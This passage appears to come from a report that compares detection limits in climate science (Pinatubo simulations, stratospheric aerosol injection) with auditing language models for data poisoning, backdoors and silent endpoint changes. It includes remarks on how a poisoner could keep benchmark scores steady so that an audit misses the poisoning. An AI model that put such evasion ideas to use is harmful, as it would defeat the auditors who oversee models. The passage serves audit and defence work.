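| Northern Hemisphere | Summer 1992 | 0.366 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Northern Hemisphere | Winter 1992 | 0.110 | 15 | 30 |
| North America | Three years | 0.153 | 10.8 | 21.5 |
| North America | Summer 1992 | 0.240 | 6.9 | 13.7 |
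| North America | Winter 1992 | 0.014 | none | none |

For North America over three years, the detection limit of 21.5 Tg exceeds the largest simulated eruption, 15 Tg. The limit is correct only if cooling keeps growing in proportion to the dose above 15 Tg, which cannot be tested with these runs. At 15 Tg, the estimated chance of detection is 74%.

In North America, the detection limit is much lower for the summer of 1992 alone than for the full three years, because summer cooling per teragram was more than twice as strong. An auditor might similarly do better with a short test of the behaviour the poison affects most than with a long average over everything. The auditor would have to choose that test beforehand, because running nine tests and reporting the best one produces a false-positive rate above the stated 5%.

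The last row has no limit because its fitted line is almost flat and slopes the wrong way, with 0.0007 °C of warming per Tg. The formula gives about 240 Tg for this slope, but that is not a meaningful limit.

### A significant average and an undetectable event

All these limits are for one eruption and one temperature record. Studies of simulated eruptions more often report whether the average of many runs differs significantly from zero, and such an average can reveal much smaller doses. Averaging nine runs of the same eruption would lower the global limit from 9.3 to 3.1 Tg.

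The 5 Tg result of Watkins and colleagues, mentioned at the start, comes from an average of this kind. They paired each of nine eruption runs with a run that was identical until the eruption but left it out. At 10 Tg, the northern temperate zone was on average 0.56 °C cooler between April and November 1992, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.86 °C. This is strong evidence of an effect, but the interval implies that the differences between individual pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.27 °C. With only one pair, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the 10 Tg eruption about two times in three and the 5 Tg eruption less than half the time.

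The results at their two doses are also not quite comparable, because an algorithm chose the periods from the data. At 5 Tg it found cooling of 0.39 °C in a shorter window, from late September to mid-November. A dose series is easier to interpret if the investigator measures the same thing at every dose.

*Volcanic stratospheric injections up to 160 Tg(S) yield a Eurasian winter warming* (DallaSanta and Polvani, 2022) centres on the difference between an average and a single event. Some climate scientists had argued that large tropical eruptions, although they cool the planet, make the following winter warmer in northern Europe and Asia. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Volcanic haze heats the tropical stratosphere, which increases the temperature contrast with the cold pole and strengthens the winds around the Arctic. The stronger winds then change the weather below in a way that brings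 mild winters to Eurasia. But recent models showed no clear winter warming after Pinatubo-sized eruptions, so DallaSanta and Polvani tested how large an eruption would have to be to produce a clear one.

They simulated equatorial eruptions of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 Tg, with 20 runs of each, and measured internal variability from 200 simulated years without an eruption. They give doses as the mass of sulphur alone, which is half the mass of sulphur dioxide, so their 20 Tg eruption corresponds to 40 Tg on the Sandia scale.

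The average warming became statistically significant at 20 Tg, where it was 0.83 °C, and reached 2.35 °C at 160 Tg. But ordinary Eurasian winter temperatures have a standard deviation of 1.78 °C, so even the largest eruption warmed winters by only about 1.3 standard deviations on average. Just 3 of the 20 simulated winters after it were more than two standard deviations warmer than normal, and at least one was unusually cold. For comparison, the 1257 Samalas eruption, the largest known of the past 2,500 years, released about 59 Tg of sulphur.

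A test on a single winter with a 5% false-positive rate would detect an eruption only if the warming was at least 2.9 °C. It would detect about 12% of the 20 Tg eruptions and 37% of the 160 Tg ones. The average warming would have to reach 5.9 °C for the test to detect 95% of eruptions.

Extrapolating from small doses also gives a badly wrong answer here. If warming kept growing at the rate seen at 20 Tg, it would reach 5.9 °C at about 141 Tg, well within the tested range, but the simulations at 160 Tg show less than half that warming. Extrapolating from a series that stopped at 20 Tg would therefore have given a precise detection limit that does not exist.

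The dose at which an average becomes significant depends heavily on the number of runs. The standard error shrinks with the square root of that number, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. DallaSanta and Polvani needed at least 16 runs for a significant result at 20 Tg, and estimated that they would need 64 at 10 Tg and 256 at 5 Tg. This agrees with an earlier study that used 100 runs per dose and found significant warming at 10 Tg but not at 5 Tg. More runs could lower the detectable dose further, but they would not make any single warm winter easier to explain.

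The smallest detectable eruption also depends on the region studied. When DallaSanta and Polvani averaged over latitudes 40 to 70° north, the warming was significant only from 80 Tg. When they moved the region ten degrees further north to capture more of the effect, the threshold fell to 20 Tg. A smaller region around the strongest warming did not help, because its winter temperatures varied much more (a standard deviation of 2.96 °C) while the average response stayed about the same.

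More recent work supports the distinction, although it also gives more support to the existence of an effect. *On CMIP6 Model Consensus for the Climate Response in Eurasian Winter* (Weber, Krüger and Fiedler, 2026) compared 15 climate models, each with at least ten runs. On average, the models simulated warming in parts of northern Eurasia in the winters after Pinatubo and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. But the average warming in northern Europe after Pinatubo was no larger than the changes seen in other winters.

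Researchers who study data poisoning can make the same mistake. Suppose they train 100 poisoned models and 100 clean ones and find a significant difference in the average rate of harmful answers. This shows that the poison has an effect, but an auditor might still be unable to tell whether a given model was poisoned, because the two groups can overlap almost completely. The detection limit depends on how many individual poisoned models cross the decision threshold.

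### Why the calculated limits are optimistic

The limits in the table assume that the effect grows linearly with the dose, which the winter data hardly support. The dose explains 42% of the variance in winter temperature for the globe, 26% for the Northern Hemisphere and almost none for North America. Wentland and colleagues advise against taking the winter confidence levels at face value, and the same caution applies to the winter limits calculated from them.

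At larger doses, the linear relationship can fail in summer as well. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Non-Linear and Distinct Responses of Temperature and Precipitation to Volcanic Eruptions*, reanalysed the simulations of DallaSanta and Polvani and found that global cooling was proportional to the dose only up to 20 Tg of sulphur. Eruptions of 40, 80 and 160 Tg all cooled the planet by about 1 °C. Larger eruptions produce larger particles, so the cooling effect of the haze stops increasing. Rainfall, however, kept decreasing up to 160 Tg. An investigator could therefore detect a very large eruption from temperature alone, but would need another measurement, such as rainfall, to tell how large it was.

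The dose at which the response becomes nonlinear may depend on the model. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Linear climate response to idealized tropical volcanic eruptions* (2024) reports that in simulations with another model, global temperature and rainfall fell in proportion to the dose between 10 and 40 Tg of sulphur.

Both sets of simulations also put the threshold for a clear global signal at about 20 Tg of sulphur, or 40 Tg of sulphur dioxide, which is more than four times the 9.3 Tg limit calculated from the Sandia results. Part of the gap probably comes from how a signal is defined. Raiter and colleagues followed the temperature through time and required the average response to leave a band of two standard deviations. The Sandia figure uses a less strict threshold and a three-year average, which smooths out much of the noise. The models and the simulated haze also differ.

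The restricted starting conditions also lower the Sandia limits. Ehrmann, Wagman and colleagues, in *Identifying Northern Hemisphere Stratospheric and Surface Temperature Responses to the Mt. Pinatubo*, compared runs that began from the conditions of June 1991 with runs from the full range of natural conditions. The eruption's effects were more consistent and statistically clearer in the restricted set. The restriction is reasonable for Pinatubo because climate scientists know what state the Pacific was in. They know this much less well for an eruption in the distant past, so the limit would be higher. Similarly, a poisoning study that starts every training run from the same model will understate the noise an auditor faces when the starting model is unknown.

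The most serious assumption is what climate scientists call the perfect-model assumption. In the Sandia study, the simulated records came from the same climate model as the line and the noise estimate, so the model's errors could not cause a mismatch. Wentland and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and that their success rates are best read as upper bounds on what real observations would allow. The detection limits calculated from their p-values are therefore too low. An audit has the same problem if its developers measure the detection limit on models they trained themselves and then apply it to a model that someone else trained on different data.

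## Detecting a climate intervention in a single record

The eruption studies could compare each simulated eruption with runs of the same years without it, but the real climate has run only once. Anyone looking for a small disturbance in it has to estimate the noise from earlier years or from climate models, and may have to wait years for the effect to stand out.

Much of the work on this problem concerns stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does, but every year. Nobody has tried it on a scale that affects the climate. Detection studies therefore use simulated interventions, or add an artificial signal to real measurements, to estimate when a test would detect the intervention.

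### Estimating the noise from the past

In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) used satellite data to calculate how large an increase in albedo must be to be detected. Albedo is the share of incoming sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.29 on average. They removed the seasonal cycle from monthly albedo data for 2000 to 2012, added an artificial increase, and tested whether albedo was significantly higher after the increase than before. They repeated the test for every possible pair of adjacent periods. The detection limit was the increase that 95% of the tests detected.

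With five years of data before the change and one year after, the limit for the whole globe was 0.002, which has about the same effect as reducing the energy reaching the climate system by 0.7 watts per square metre. The formula for independent, normally distributed noise gives nearly the same answer. Global monthly albedo has a standard deviation of 0.0015, so the difference between a 60-month average and a 12-month average has a standard deviation of

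0.0015 × √(1/60 + 1/12) ≈ 0.00047

and 3.29 times this is 0.0016.

The earlier record sets a floor on the detection limit. In the same formula, the term 1/60 remains however long the record after the change becomes, so the limit cannot fall below about 0.0006. An auditor with only a few clean models faces a similar floor, because measuring the suspect model more precisely does not reduce the uncertainty about the clean average.

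Seidel and colleagues' method suits anyone who has one real record and can add a known signal to it. It has two weaknesses. The test periods overlap heavily, so they contain far fewer independent cases than the number of tests suggests. An increase added to the record also cannot set off the further changes in clouds or winds that a real intervention might cause.

### How duration substitutes for dose

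The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of an effect divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At a 5% false-positive rate, a ratio of 1 gives a 26% chance of detection, and a 95% chance requires a ratio of 3.29.

If an intervention shifts every year's temperature by the same amount, and the years vary independently, averaging n years gives

signal-to-noise ratio after n years = ratio for one year × √n

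Suppose the yearly noise is 0.1 °C and the average temperature without the intervention is known. A steady cooling of 0.1 °C then takes 11 years to reach 3.29 standard errors. Halving the cooling to 0.05 °C quadruples the time to 44 years.

An intervention that starts gradually behaves differently, because the signal grows while the noise averages out. If the cooling increases by r each year and the yearly noise is s, the fitted trend reaches a ratio of 3.29 after about

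n = (11.4 × s / r)^(2/3)

years. With the same noise, cooling that grows by 0.02 °C a year takes 15 years to detect, and half that rate takes 24. Halving the rate therefore lengthens the wait by only about 60%.

Detection takes longer in practice because the ocean carries warmth and cold over from one year to the next. If the correlation between successive years is 0.5 and halves with each additional year of separation, 33 years of data contain about as much information as 11 independent years.

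Climate scientists call the date when a signal becomes distinguishable from the noise its "time of emergence". Like a detection limit, this date depends on the chosen threshold. A signal-to-noise threshold of 1 gives a much earlier date than a threshold of 3.

Short tests can require very large interventions. In the equatorial belt, Seidel and colleagues found a detection limit of 0.01 for a year-long increase in albedo, about the size of the increase after the Pinatubo eruption. For a three-month increase, the limit was about 0.03. Averaging over fewer months would by itself have raised the limit less than twofold, but three monthly values may also be too few to estimate the scatter reliably.

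Experimenters who control an intervention can make its effect easier to detect by switching it on and off, which separates the effect from slow changes such as greenhouse warming. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) estimated that a temperature change of 0.1 °C, switched on and off in a six-year cycle, could reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 in 25 years.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) examined this trade-off in *Can we test geoengineering?* by dimming the sun in a climate model in cycles of 2 to 64 years. They calculated that a ten-year test, with about a tenth of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, could put only a loose upper bound on the temperature response, 1.5 °C above the estimated response with 90% confidence. Measuring the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a much stronger test.

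They also found that a short, strong test produces a different climate from a long, weak one. Relative to the change in temperature, rainfall over India responded about six times as strongly to a two-year cycle as to a 64-year cycle, because land reacts to dimming faster than the ocean does. A short test could therefore detect a much larger loss of rain than a lasting deployment would cause.

Climate scientists can collect more evidence by waiting, because each new year brings partly new weather. Auditors of a finished language model have no real equivalent, because every further question they ask it draws on the same training run.

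### Choosing the null hypothesis

A null hypothesis describes what the record would look like without the intervention. Suppose temperatures stay flat for twenty years while greenhouse gases keep rising. The record shows no effect if the null hypothesis is an unchanging climate, but it is evidence of strong cooling if the null hypothesis includes the warming that should have occurred.

Standard detection studies use internal variability alone as the null hypothesis. *The detectability of climate engineering* (Bürger and Cubasch, 2015) instead uses the gradual warming that continued greenhouse gas emissions would cause. Lo compared the two approaches in doctoral research at the University of Reading, using a scenario that injects 5 Tg of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 while greenhouse gas concentrations rise moderately. Across seven climate models, the average warming between 2010–2029 and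 2030–2069 was 0.81 °C without the injections and 0.28 °C with them.

The standard approach estimates two scale factors at once:

observed temperature = β₁ × response to greenhouse gases + β₂ × response to injections + noise

It detects the injections if the interval for β₂ excludes zero. But both responses are smooth curves over a few decades, so strong warming combined with strong cooling can fit the record about as well as weak warming combined with weak cooling. This widens the interval for β₂ and delays detection, much as similar fingerprints made it hard to tell a 7 Tg eruption from a 10 Tg one.

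The alternative subtracts the expected warming, taken as the average of 114 simulations without injections, then looks for the injections' effect in what remains. It has only one scale factor to estimate. Its noise includes the differences among the simulations as well as ordinary variability, because nobody knows exactly how much the planet would have warmed without injections. If the real warming were slower than nearly all the simulations projected, the shortfall could look like an effect of the injections.

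Lo tested both approaches on simulated temperature records from five climate models, always taking the expected response from a different model than the record. This avoids the perfect-model assumption that makes the eruption limits too optimistic. The share of the 44 comparisons that detected the injections depended on the null hypothesis, but even more on how the data were smoothed:

| Null hypothesis | Smoothing | Result |
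|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | None | 64% of comparisons needed 25 years or more |
| Internal variability | 14-year trend | 66% needed less than 10 years |
| Continued warming | 14-year trend | 80% needed less than 10 years |

The trend filter estimates each year's climate from a line fitted to the previous 14 years, which removes much of the noise without delaying the signal. A plain average over the same 14 years lags by about seven years, and many comparisons that used it still needed more than 30 years.

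With a ten-year record, even the best combination misses about one case in five, so 5 Tg a year is below the 95% detection limit. The 44 comparisons reuse only eleven simulated records, so the percentages are less certain than they would be from 44 independent comparisons.

An auditor has to estimate the effect of declared fine-tuning, much as a climate scientist has to estimate the warming expected without an intervention. An error in the auditor's estimate can be mistaken for the effect of poisoned training data, just as unexpectedly slow warming can be mistaken for cooling from aerosol injections.

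### Effects that the intervention is designed to hide

Planners of aerosol injection would try to keep its side effects small, which makes them hard to detect. *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (2019) examines how long it would take to distinguish a climate held at 1.5 °C of warming by injections from one with the same warming but less greenhouse gas. It uses 20 simulations in which injections at four latitudes control the global temperature and the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles.

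An accepted manuscript of *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* projected that the change in global rainfall would pass a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 after 11 years, although the published abstract omits this figure. Local changes take far longer to detect. For precipitation minus evaporation, the water left for soils and rivers, only 30% of the land area would reach a ratio of 1 by the end of the century. A ratio of 1 is a lenient standard because a single test would usually miss the effect at that level.

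In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) studied the harder problem of when an observer could tell which injection strategy was in use. They used existing simulations of five strategies that distributed the injections differently, such as releasing everything at the equator or splitting it between 60° north and 60° south. All five began in 2035 and aimed for the same global temperature, 1.0 °C above the pre-industrial level.

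The researchers had three runs of each strategy. They trained a statistical classifier on two runs, tested it on single years from the third, and repeated this until each run had served as the test. To measure how accurate the classifier could be by chance, they shuffled the strategy labels 10,000 times and recorded the highest accuracy in any year of each shuffle. They chose a threshold that only 20% of the shuffles exceeded, and required the real accuracy to stay above it for two consecutive years. Both rules guard against the false alarms that come from checking 35 years and reporting the best one. An auditor who checks a long series of model versions would need a similar correction.

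The strategies became distinguishable in 2043, eight years after the start, using global and regional temperature, rainfall and sea ice combined. Using global averages alone, they became distinguishable in 2049. Accuracy peaked at 87%, compared with 20% for guessing. Global temperature alone was no better than chance, because every strategy adjusted its injections each year to keep that temperature on target. A poisoner could similarly adjust the poisoned data until a model's score on a well-known test stayed the same. An auditor would then have to combine several weaker signals that the poisoner had not controlled.

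The exact dates are uncertain. Changing one setting of the classifier moved the 2043 result to 2039 or 2049. With three runs per strategy, each year's accuracy is also calculated from only 15 classifications.

Other questions can be answered sooner. Petchetti and Visioni report that Labe and colleagues found in 2023 that a classifier could be used to detect whether injections were taking place after about five years, from land temperature alone. Dong and colleagues could identify the latitude of an injection after only about two years when the injection amounts were not adjusted to meet a common temperature target.

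The amount of cooling mattered too. Petchetti and Visioni applied their classifier to runs with one of the five strategies at three levels of cooling. Depending on the measurements used, the highest probability it gave to the correct strategy in any year was between 0.25 and 0.41 with the least cooling, and between 0.70 and 0.91 with the most.

### Lowering the limit by explaining part of the noise

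No volcanic eruption since 2000 has released nearly as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo. The 2022 Hunga eruption in Tonga released about 1 Tg, far below the 9.3 Tg limit calculated for global temperature. Even so, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2018) report in *Identifying the Climate Signals of Early 21st Century Volcanic Eruptions* that the effects of early 21st-century eruptions are detectable once researchers statistically remove the variability due to El Niño. The signals appear in top-of-atmosphere radiation, atmospheric temperature and moisture, and sea surface temperature.

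If a known cause explains a share R² of the variance in the noise, removing its effect multiplies the detection limit by √(1 − R²). If El Niño accounted for half the variance in the three-year temperature averages, removing its effect would lower the limit from 9.3 to about 6.6 Tg, still well above the size of these eruptions. Other factors therefore probably contributed substantially to the detections. Santer and colleagues considered a series of eruptions, whose effects can add up, and some of the measurements, such as radiation, respond more directly to volcanic haze than surface temperature does.

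The correction can also remove part of the signal. El Niño events coincided with the eruptions of El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991, so it is hard to divide the temperature change between the two causes. An auditor might similarly correct a harm score for the length of a model's answers. If the poisoned data makes the answers longer, the correction will remove some of its effect.

### The smallest detectable injection

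Observers could detect an injection much sooner by measuring the particles instead of the climate. Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, simulated continuous injections of 1 and 2 Tg of sulphur a year (2 and 4 Tg of sulphur dioxide). They calculated what a satellite would measure when viewing sunrises and sunsets through the haze. In the first month, the smaller injection did not exceed natural variability by more than two standard deviations, but both injections did once the haze had built up, which took about two years.

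Both doses were detectable, so the study shows only that the detection limit for an established haze is below 2 Tg of sulphur dioxide a year under these conditions. The team also measured natural variability from only three years, 2002 to 2004, when the stratosphere was close to its undisturbed state. Haze from a recent eruption would make a small injection harder to recognise.

In *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) simulated an instrument that could detect a few tonnes of sulphur dioxide within hours to days. In one test, it measured 3.1 tonnes when the simulation contained 3.4. But the European Space Agency did not select the instrument for launch, and the paper concludes that existing satellites cannot quickly detect weak early injections.

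Larger programmes would be difficult to hide. In *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) argue that other countries would notice the sulphur plumes and fleets of aircraft long before the injections changed their climate. Small experiments could stay secret. Spotting the aircraft is like reading a model's training data, because both can reveal an intervention without showing that it has had any effect.

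None of these studies gives a minimum detectable injection for each place and time. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, September 2026) announced a roadmap of 45 research activities from the organisation Reflective. Reflective lists that minimum, for current and planned instruments, as a result researchers have yet to produce. For one planned experiment, Reflective's *Supplementary methods* roughly estimates that 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, spread over one hemisphere in one season, might remain detectable. That is one eightieth of the smaller yearly amount Lange and colleagues tested.

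## Detecting small changes by comparison with a reference model

An auditor with a reference model has an undisturbed copy to compare against, which climate scientists lack, and can query both models as often as the budget allows. The auditor can then test whether the audited model is still the same as the reference. The noise in this test is the difference between two sets of answers from one unchanged model.

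### Sources of noise in a model's answers

Much of the noise is deliberate, because chat software usually picks each word at random. The model computes a score z for every token (a word or word fragment), and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. A sampling seed, separate from the training seed, fixes the random draws.

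*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how this randomness affects refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five seeds at each. An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels across the 20 settings. When only the seed varied, the average share of requests with differing labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label for that request only 92.5% of the time.

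Many of these flips cancel out in an overall refusal rate, so they matter most to an audit that relies on a few prompts. The choice of prompts also matters, because Llama's answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while its answers about self-harm hardly varied.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all randomness. At that setting, Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes this kind of variation to servers processing several users' requests together, in batches whose size changes with demand. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.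 Operators can remove this noise, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing so.

The program that runs the model can make a larger difference. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran the same models on the same hardware at temperature 0 with six different programs. One model's score on a set of mathematics problems differed by up to 16.6 percentage points between programs, and its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training differed by 8.9 points. Repeating the test does not average out this difference. An auditor has to run both models on the same software, or risk mistaking a software difference for an effect of training.

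Judges add their own errors. Larsen's two AI judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. For each of 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times, yet one judge labelled the identical answers differently in 9 of these sets. A test that uses the model's probabilities directly needs neither a judge nor randomly sampled words, so the remaining noise is mainly numerical.

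### TinyChange, a dose series of model changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a test of this kind. To find out how small a change it could detect, they built TinyChange, a benchmark that takes one model and produces 58 altered versions of it. The doses rise in powers of two:

| Type of change | Doses | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, one conversation per step | 10 |
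| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, one conversation per step | 10 |
| Pruning (setting weights to zero), smallest weights first | 1/1,024 of the weights up to all of them | 11 |
| Pruning, weights chosen at random | 1/1,024 of the weights up to all of them | 11 |
| Random noise added to every weight | Standard deviation from 1/32,768 to 1 | 16 |

They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 altered versions. The fine-tuning data came from real conversations between users and GPT-4. They chose this ordinary material because it resembles what the models already produce and should therefore be hard to detect.

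TinyChange is the language-model test most like the Pinatubo simulations. It has graded doses, holds the starting model fixed, and includes a zero dose, in which each original model is compared with itself 1,000 times. But Wentland and colleagues ran fifteen simulations of each eruption size, while TinyChange has one altered version of each model at each dose and measures it 1,000 times. Its results therefore include the noise in a model's outputs but not the variation between training runs. A single fine-tuning step on a different conversation might be easier or harder to detect.

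### A permutation test on one token

The test, called log-probability tracking, sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, usually as logarithms. These fluctuate slightly from request to request, so the test compares averages:

1. Send the prompt ten times to the reference model and ten times to the model under test.
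2. For each token that appears in any of the lists, average its log probability over the ten requests to each model. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
4. Pool the 20 requests, split them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
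5. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the real S is 0.06 and only 12 of 1,000 random splits reach that value. The p-value is then 0.012, below a 5% cutoff, so the auditor concludes that the models differ. If the models were identical, it would not matter which request went to which model, and the real split would look like any other. The test therefore does not assume that the noise is normally distributed.

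Fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout the model, so one token can reveal training on an unrelated subject. This could help an auditor detect backdoors without guessing the trigger phrase. But TinyChange contains no poisoned data, so it offers no direct evidence that the test detects backdoors.

### What the test detected

Chauvin and colleagues compared their test with two others. The first compares the two models' accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. The second, model equality testing, compares the text of the models' 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

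They scored each test by its AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of changed models a test flags against the share of unchanged models it flags, as the threshold for flagging loosens. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Test | Overall AUC (95% interval) | Smallest pruned share with an AUC of about 0.9 | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
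|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |

The first two tests have similar overall scores with overlapping intervals, but the pruning results separate them much more clearly. Log-probability tracking still worked at the smallest dose, 1/1,024, so its limit could be even lower. The researchers also report that it detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. Each step was small, with a learning rate (the setting that scales each adjustment) of one millionth.

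All three tests did poorly on low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, restricting how the model can change. In the smallest model, one ordinary training step moved the weights by a total distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one low-rank step moved them by only 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 low-rank steps to move the weights as far as one ordinary step.

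The number of training examples is therefore a poor measure of dose unless the training method is also fixed. Both methods used the same learning rate here, but low-rank fine-tuning is usually done with a much higher one, so a real low-rank run would probably be easier to detect than these results suggest.

### Why an AUC of 0.9 is not a detection limit

Chauvin and colleagues treat an AUC of 0.9 as good performance. A detection limit requires a fixed false-positive rate, whereas the AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones so lenient that no auditor would use them. If scores for changed and unchanged models follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUC converts into detection rates as follows:

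| AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

By this calculation, a test with an AUC of 0.9 would miss more than 40% of changed models at the usual 5% false-positive rate. The 95% detection limit is the dose at which the AUC reaches 0.99. With other distributions, an AUC of 0.9 could correspond to a detection rate anywhere from 0% to about 95%. The overall figure of 0.915 averages over changes ranging from barely perceptible to the removal of every weight, so it doesn't describe any particular dose.

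Frequent testing requires a false-positive rate much lower than 5%, because an hourly test at 5% would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed.

An auditor can make up for a stricter threshold by sending more requests, which are very cheap here. If the noise in separate requests is independent, sending 40 requests to each model instead of 10 would halve the noise in the comparison. Under the same normal approximation, a change detected 57% of the time would then be detected about 98% of the time. More requests are enough because the auditor only needs to know whether these two models are identical, not how they compare with other legitimate training runs.

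### When the interface returns only text

Only 23% of the working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider offers a model to other programs.) A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presents a test that needs only the text of the replies. The test uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

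A low temperature greatly magnifies any change in such a tie. Suppose fine-tuning raises one token's score above the other's by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of the replies rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At temperature 0.001, its share rises from 50% to 99.995%, according to the formula for token probabilities. If one token is clearly ahead from the start, lowering the temperature instead hides a small change, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

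The researchers also derived the best performance any test could achieve when the change in the weights is small. At 5% false positives and 95% detection, the requirement is

size of the change × √(number of requests) × sensitivity of the prompt = 3.29

This is Currie's detection limit again. Sensitivity here means how strongly the probabilities respond to that particular change, relative to the sampling noise. Doubling a prompt's sensitivity helps as much as quadrupling the number of requests.

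To find border inputs, the researchers send each of a set of short prompts three times at temperature 0 and keep the prompts whose replies differ. They then record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. In each later check, they collect three more replies per prompt and measure how far these depart from the reference. Three replies to a single prompt are too few, since a prompt with an exact two-way tie between tokens gives the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

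On an extended version of TinyChange, with nine models and up to 4,096 fine-tuning steps, the test reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only test reached 0.88 but cost $67. For a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, the new test's AUC was 0.87, which under the normal approximation means detecting about 48% of changes at a 5% false positive rate. The test can be used on many commercial endpoints but not all, since a search of 131 found border inputs on 73% to 78% of them, depending on how thorough the search was.

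### What monitoring of live endpoints found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also used log-probability tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They sent hourly requests for more than four months and compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it. Because they had no record of when the models had really changed, they set a very strict rule and counted a change only when S was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

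They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The strict rule limits what the monitoring could detect. An S of 1.0 means that log probabilities shifted by 1 on average, so a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. One fine-tuning step is unlikely to cause so large a shift, so the sensitivity measured on TinyChange does not carry over to the live results. Comparing each day with the one before could also miss a model that drifts slowly.

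The text-only test, run daily on 53 endpoints for 23 days, found eight lasting changes. A public notice from the provider Together AI independently confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects 800 short replies per round, compares each round with the same baseline, and adds up the evidence until it detects a change. In controlled trials, the system immediately detected a new model version, different serving software and a switch to less precise weights, but it took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Adding up evidence can reveal a change too small to detect in any single round, provided the change persists.

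### A change is not necessarily harmful

All these tests can detect that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful, which is a weakness in a safety audit. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint run by Parasail in December 2025, the provider confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, nearly every check of one model raised an alarm. Declared fine-tuning would also set off the tests. An auditor who investigated every alarm could spend most of their time looking into routine maintenance.

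One remedy is to count routine variation as part of the noise. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *API-TAIL* for a related problem, in which a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. They ran the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that differed in temperature, system prompt and repetition penalty. For each configuration, they found the threshold that 5% of honest audits would exceed, and they used the highest one.

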